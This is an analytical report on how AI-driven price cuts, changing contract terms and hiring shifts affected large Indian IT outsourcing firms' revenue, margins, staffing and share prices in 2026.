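In the September quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, TCS's revenue in rupees was 18% higher than a year earlier (Outlook Business, *TCS Net Profit Rises 8% To Rs 10,431 Crore In September Quarter*). The table compares that quarter with the same one in 2026, using figures from IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026), Dhruvaraj's *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026) and Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

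| TCS | September quarter 2022 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about Rs 550 billion | Rs 732 billion |
| Net profit | Rs 104 billion | Rs 139 billion |
| Operating margin | 24% | 24% |
| Staff at the end of the quarter | 616,000 | 598,056 |
| Staff added in the quarter | 9,840 | 4,258 |
| Share price just before the results | Rs 3,121 | Rs 2,075 |

TCS's revenue and profit both rose by about a third in rupees, but much of that increase came from the rupee's fall against the dollar. Its AI revenue was running at $3.1 billion a year, more than a tenth of the company's total, so total revenue for the quarter was less than $7.75 billion. That implies an exchange rate of at least 94 rupees to the dollar, compared with about 80 in 2022. In dollars, quarterly revenue rose from about $6.9 billion to at most $7.75 billion, or no more than 3% a year. Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains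 Flat* similarly found that quarterly revenue stayed between $7.4 billion and $7.7 billion up to September 2025.

The next table covers six large suppliers in the September quarter of 2026. The companies calculate growth from the same quarter of 2025 in constant currency, as if exchange rates had not changed. The staff changes for Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), and the Cognizant figures come from Yang's *Cognizant Earnings* (2026). Cognizant is an American company with a large Indian workforce.

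| Company | Revenue growth over a year | Operating margin | Change in staff, June to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 2.8% | 24% | +4,258 |
| Infosys | 1.5% | 21% | +4,480 |
| HCLTech | 2.6% | 18.2% | +6,450 |
| Wipro | 0.6% | 16.5% | −6,716 |
| Tech Mahindra | 7.2% | 14.8% | +1,928 |
| Cognizant | 5% | 16.3% | see below |

Press reports often give growth since the previous quarter rather than over the year, which makes HCLTech look much stronger than the others. It grew by 2.3% between the June and September quarters, but by only 2.6% over the whole year. Cognizant had 356,700 staff in June 2026, 900 fewer than in March but 12,900 more than a year earlier (Cognizant, 2026).

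Infosys' revenue growth has slowed. The company reported yearly growth of 2.9% for the September quarter of 2025 (Infosys, 2025). Growth reached 4.1% in the March quarter of 2026, then fell to 2.4% in the June quarter (Infosys, 2026) and 1.5% in the September quarter. In April, Infosys forecast growth of 1.5 to 3.5% for the year to March 2027 (Infosys, *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%*, 2026). It lowered the top of that range to 3% in July, and in October it cut the forecast to 1 to 2% (Dhruvaraj, *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*, 2026).

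Some of the remaining growth comes from buying other companies. Cognizant spent $1.3 billion on acquisitions in the first half of 2026, including $634 million for Astreya, which manages IT systems for large technology companies. Analysts at the bank BNP Paribas reviewed the results of 15 Indian suppliers and expect their growth excluding acquisitions to slow in the year to March 2027, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026).

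The slowdown extends beyond Indian companies. Accenture, based in Dublin, forecast in October that slow growth would continue, according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026).

Mid-sized suppliers have done much better. In the June quarter, revenue in dollars rose by 16% at Persistent Systems and by a third at Coforge, and both had grown by at least 10% a year for eight quarters or more, according to the Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News. These figures include sales from any companies they bought. Phil Fersht, head of the research firm HFS, told Reuters that smaller firms win work by assigning senior people quickly and being flexible about price. AI has also made it less important to have hundreds of spare programmers. The large firms are therefore struggling partly because other Indian suppliers are taking their clients.

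### How AI lowers what clients pay

AI-driven price cuts reduce an outsourcing firm's revenue mainly when contracts come up for renewal. Analysts at the Japanese bank Nomura estimate that clients now get 25 to 40% off at renewal because of AI, up from a typical 15 to 25% before. The cuts are deepest in application development, maintenance and infrastructure services, according to Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026).

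A 40% discount on renewals cuts a supplier's revenue by less than 40% in a given year, because only some of its contracts expire. Clients would have got part of the discount without AI, which accounts for roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of it. The table shows how much revenue a supplier loses to those extra points, assuming the same amount of work comes up for renewal each year.

| Length of contracts | Revenue up for renewal each year | Revenue lost each year to the extra discount |
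|---|---|---|
| Five years | 20% | 2 to 3% |
| Four years | 25% | 2.5 to 3.8% |
| Three years | 33% | 3.3 to 5% |

Nomura estimates that AI price deflation will reduce the Indian suppliers' revenue by 3 to 4% in the year to March 2027, which is about the same as the table's figure for contracts of three to four years. Industry executives told Reuters that clients are signing shorter contracts because AI has made the future so uncertain. Shorter contracts matter, as the table shows, because clients get the next price cut sooner, and that cut can reflect improvements in AI. Analysts at the ratings agency Crisil report that AI is also causing some clients to renegotiate existing deals, according to IANS's *India’s IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026).

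Suppliers also lose some work altogether, because clients use AI to do it in-house. A client that takes back $10 million of work costs the supplier about as much revenue as a 30% discount on $33 million of renewals. Average discount figures leave out this loss, so they understate the effect of AI.

Sandeep Kalra, chief executive of Persistent, told Reuters that clients wanted the same work done faster and for 25 to 30% less. If Persistent had cut all its prices by 25%, it would have needed to do 55% more work to grow revenue by 16%, as it did. But probably only a minority of its contracts have changed price so far, and clients may not get everything they ask for. Kalra also said AI was helping Persistent win larger deals.

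Cognizant reports that a team of seven used Devin, Cognition's coding agent, to convert old software for the freight company Odyssey Logistics. The client saved 37% compared with the conventional approach (Gandharv, 2026, *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*), though that figure depends on an estimate of what the conventional approach would have cost. If the whole saving came off Cognizant's bill, Cognizant would need about 1.6 such jobs to earn what one used to bring in.

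### Who gets the saving

A supplier's profit depends on how it and the customer share the savings from AI. In February 2026 Cognizant and Daimler Truck, a German lorry maker, agreed to split those savings, people familiar with the terms told Reuters. The percentages are not public. Suppose a supplier charges $100 for a job that costs it $80, and AI halves that cost. The supplier's profit would stay at $20 if the customer received the whole saving, and rise to $60 if the supplier kept it.

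| Outcome | Price | Cost | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $80 | $20 | 20% |
| They split the saving equally | $80 | $40 | $40 | 50% |
| The client gets all of it | $60 | $40 | $20 | 33% |
| The price falls in proportion to the cost | $50 | $40 | $10 | 20% |

In the second row, the supplier's revenue falls by a fifth while its profit doubles. In the last row, its margin stays the same but its profit on the job halves. The last row probably describes the large Indian firms' older kinds of work best, because their margins have been fairly steady and their clients have a strong bargaining position. Profit on that work could therefore be falling even though margins are steady. However, real savings are usually smaller than in this example, and the firms also spend money on AI tools and training.

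HCLTech took on more risk in a June 2025 deal with E.ON, a German energy company. It will manage E.ON's cloud systems for several years but receive nothing for the first year. After that, its payments depend on efficiency gains and agreed business results, according to two people familiar with the deal. HCLTech must therefore cover the first year's staff costs itself, and it bears the loss if the savings are disappointing. A small supplier could hardly afford such terms, so contracts like this may give large firms back some of the advantage they have lost because of AI.

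Cognizant has moved away from hourly billing more slowly than these cases might suggest. Nearly 58% of its revenue in the September quarter came from fixed-price work or per-transaction charges, a little over five percentage points more than in 2022. More than half of its revenue therefore already didn't depend directly on hours when ChatGPT came out. At TCS, about 80% of contracts in business services such as finance and human resources now tie payment to outcomes, though this figure doesn't cover its software work. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the share had doubled since late 2023.

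Fixed-price contracts delay the price declines caused by AI until the contracts end. Tech Mahindra's managers say they are using AI more in these contracts to cut the effort required. At renewal, however, the client will know that the work has become cheaper to do.

### Will new work make up for the cuts?

Suppliers also earn money from helping clients use AI. AI work accounted for 8.2% of Infosys's revenue in the June quarter and 10.5% in the September quarter. Total revenue grew by 1.2% between the two quarters, so revenue from everything else must have fallen by about 1.3%, or about 5% a year if the decline continued at that rate. Some of this fall could come from Infosys relabelling existing kinds of work as AI. EconoTimes also warns that suppliers define AI revenue differently. HCLTech's "advanced AI" revenue of $219 million, for example, can't be compared directly with the TCS figure.

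Analysts agree that new AI work will eventually outgrow the price cuts, but disagree about how long that will take.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Crisil, ratings agency | July | Muted growth until at least March 2028 |
| CLSA, broker | August | AI work could outweigh price deflation by the year to March 2030 |
| BNP Paribas, bank and broker | November | Companies expect a recovery in the year to March 2028 |
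| Systematix, broker | November | Price pressure could increase before new demand outweighs it |
| Nomura, bank and broker | December | The drag on revenue could start to ease within two to three quarters |

Nomura bases its forecast on much of the industry's business having already gone through one round of price cuts, and on comments from TCS, Infosys and Cognizant that price deflation is no longer speeding up. Systematix agrees that pricing pressure was roughly stable in the September quarter, but argues that better models could increase it, according to Webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). They disagree about whether the second round of cuts will be as deep as the first. Two successive cuts of 30% would leave a price at 49% of its original level. Systematix's caution seems better founded, because clients based the prices they negotiated in 2025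 on that year's AI, and the next negotiations will take account of much more capable agents.

Webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026) reports that CLSA's analysts found no sign of a major contraction in large deals or in big companies' IT budgets because of AI, and that most suppliers' order books had grown over the year. But some of those orders came from clients that were giving the same work to fewer suppliers in return for a lower price, so one supplier's new order was another's lost contract. Orders also take years to become revenue. Infosys signed $5.2 billion of large deals in the September quarter, up from $3.1 billion a year earlier, but lowered its growth forecast at the same time. Venu Lambu, chief executive of the supplier LTM, said in October that competition had pushed prices for traditional large deals to a level that was becoming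 "a bit unmanageable".

None of these forecasters is neutral. Brokers earn money when investors trade shares, often depend on access to the managers of the companies they cover, and may also sell those companies banking services. Crisil mainly judges whether firms can repay their debts, and it expects the large suppliers to have no trouble because they borrow little. Khosla has the opposite bias to the brokers because he was an early investor in OpenAI. The expected date of the recovery has also been slipping. BNP Paribas describes it as moving into the year to March 2028, and CLSA's date of 2030 is too far off to test soon.

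### More graduates, fewer experienced staff

The five largest Indian suppliers (TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra) added 16,055 staff between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. This growth is hard to reconcile with Khosla's forecast, but the comparison with 2025 exaggerates the improvement because TCS cut about 20,000 staff in a single quarter that year (The Week, *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins*, 2025). Without that cut, the five firms would have added about 23,000 people in those months of 2025, more than in 2026.

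The 16,055 is also small for firms that together employ well over a million people. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, expects the five to add fewer than 40,000 people over the full year, the fewest in a decade. Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs warns against reading the September quarter's hiring as a revival, because graduates usually join in the second half of the calendar year. TCS's finance chief said the company had deliberately enlarged its bench, so some of its new staff are not yet earning revenue.

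Most of the new staff are recent graduates, known as freshers. HCLTech added 6,450 people in the September quarter, and 6,136 of them were freshers. Infosys hired 8,000 freshers in six months, but its total staff grew by only about 4,500, so the number of experienced staff must have fallen by about 3,500. Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the staffing company TeamLease Digital, says that layoffs have fallen most heavily on people with five to twelve years' experience in application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and user support. Sharma also says that hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering roles is growing by about 16% a year, while overall IT hiring has fallen by 3%.

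This is nearly the opposite of what Raymond and Dillon found at Western companies, where junior hiring fell most. One explanation is that, under the Indian suppliers' billing model, replacing seniors with juniors is the quickest way to protect the margin when prices fall. New graduates may also have learned to use AI tools from the start, in which case a junior with an agent might be able to do work that used to require a developer with eight years' experience. But replacing seniors could backfire if the suppliers lose the people who can review the code.

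It also isn't yet clear that the suppliers have broken the link between revenue and headcount. Vasu calls it "largely still linear". Cognizant's staff grew by 3.8% in the year to June 2026, almost as fast as its revenue, which grew by 4.5%. In the September quarter, its revenue per employee, excluding trainees, was a little over 3% higher than a year earlier. TCS has gone further, with 3% fewer staff than in 2022 and somewhat more revenue in dollars. Wipro looks most like a firm that is reducing its workforce because of AI. From June to September, its revenue was flat, its headcount fell by 6,716 and its margin rose by half a percentage point. It had also hired only 1,000 campus graduates by October, although it plans to match last year's 7,500 by March.

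### Why share prices fell while profits rose

By August 2026, the ten companies in the Nifty IT index had lost a combined $73 billion of market value that year. When TCS published its September results, its shares had fallen 35.7% since January. They were a third cheaper than in October 2022, although its quarterly profit in rupees was a third higher, so investors were paying about half as much for each rupee of quarterly profit.

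A fall like that mostly reflects investors' expectations of future profits. A long period without growth would justify paying half as much for the shares, even if the industry survives. Investors may also be wrong. The 15 companies that BNP Paribas covers had fallen by about 23% in 2026 before their September results, then rose by a median of 5% because the results were less bad than investors had feared. Cognizant's shares, by contrast, fell by 6% on the day it cut its growth forecast, though Yang, an analyst at the investment research company Morningstar, considers them undervalued.

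### Causes other than AI

Crisil describes the present weakness as a four-year slowdown, which puts its start around the time ChatGPT came out and well before companies had coding agents. TCS's annual growth fell from 18% in rupees in 2022 to 2.8% in constant currency in 2026. Some of the 18% came from a weaker rupee, but the 3 to 4% drag that Nomura attributes to AI can still explain only part of the fall.

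Clients in the United States and Europe have been cutting discretionary spending, meaning projects they can postpone, such as a new customer app. Banks have been an exception. Cognizant (2026) reported 12% growth in financial services for the September quarter, and HCLTech's revenue from banking and insurance grew 7.1%. Banks own a lot of the old code that AI is good at migrating, so their spending would probably be weak too if AI were the main reason for the slowdown. This evidence is only suggestive, because banks may also be spending more on technology for other reasons.

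Nomura also lists high energy prices and an uncertain world economy among the pressures on the industry. The conflict in the Middle East probably contributes to both, but its effect is hard to separate from clients' general caution. The conflict would most likely delay projects rather than remove the need for them, so the delayed work could return, unlike work that AI agents have taken over.

A weaker rupee has helped the Indian firms, which earn mostly foreign currency and pay many of their staff in rupees. Crisil expected the rupee to lose 5 to 7% of its value in the year to March 2027. A supplier with a 21% margin that pays half of its costs in rupees would have $39.50 of rupee costs per $100 of revenue. A 6% fall in the rupee would cut those costs by about $2.40, raising the margin to 23.4% if nothing else changed. Infosys's margin was 21% in the September quarters of both 2025 and 2026,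 while TCS's fell from 25.2% to 24%. Lower prices, wage rises and other costs therefore seem to have offset the firms' gains from the rupee. Crisil expects the currency to help less after March 2027.

American policy has made it more expensive to send staff to clients. Tighter visa rules have led Indian suppliers to hire more subcontractors in the United States, and the cost of subcontracting has surged, according to Business Standard. TCS also attributes its extra subcontractors to short-term skill shortages. The US Labor Department has suspended labour certification, a step in employing foreign workers, but Cognizant told investors that this would not affect it because it already has more staff in America. Visa rules affect onsite work much more than work done in India, so they may encourage clients to send more work abroad.

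Under a U.S. law passed in July 2025, companies can deduct the cost of developing software in the United States from their taxable profits immediately, but must spread the deduction for development abroad over 15 years. With a 21% tax rate and an 8% annual discount rate, the delay makes foreign development about 11% more expensive relative to domestic work. That would raise the offshore rate in the distance model from $35 to about $39 an hour, and offshoring would stop saving money when AI made developers about 3.05 times as fast, instead of 3.25. The tax rule therefore hurts offshore suppliers, but it is a much smaller threat to them than AI agents.

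The growth of captive centres, the offices that clients run themselves in India, is harder to separate from AI. The large listed suppliers' sales have been falling relative to India's software services exports since 2018, and much of that period came before generative AI. CLSA lists the centres as a lasting source of pressure on suppliers. AI could speed up the shift if a small team in a client's own Bangalore office can now do work that once needed a supplier's large team. Executives have told Reuters that clients are taking work in-house, and some of that work may be staying in India. India's software exports grew by 8.2% in the year to March 2026, according to the Reserve Bank, while Infosys grew by 3.1%, which fits this explanation.

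Some work may also move from captive centres to IT suppliers. Nomura expects large companies to sell their centres to suppliers over the next 12 to 24 months to free up the money invested in them. These sales would increase the suppliers' revenue and headcount without creating new work for Indian programmers.

### Is it different outside India?

Other countries' results are harder to compare because few have several suppliers as large as India's that publish quarterly accounts. The Philippine outsourcing workforce grew by about 4% in 2025, faster than the workforces of the large Indian suppliers. But the Philippine industry depends much more on customer support than on software, and AI agents may affect the two at different speeds.

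In Vietnam and Eastern Europe, too, the largest suppliers are much smaller than TCS. The growth of Persistent and Coforge suggests that size matters less now, so this may be less of a handicap than it was. Eastern European firms that sell mainly to Western Europe are also less exposed to American visa and tax rules. But their developers generally cost more than Indian ones, so a smaller productivity gain from AI would remove the saving for clients. If an Eastern European developer costs $50 an hour and the coordination cost stays at $20,000, offshoring in the distance model would stop saving money once AI made developers 2.5 times as fast. Being closer to clients should lower the coordination cost, though, and at $15,000 the threshold would be 3.3 times, almost the same as for India.
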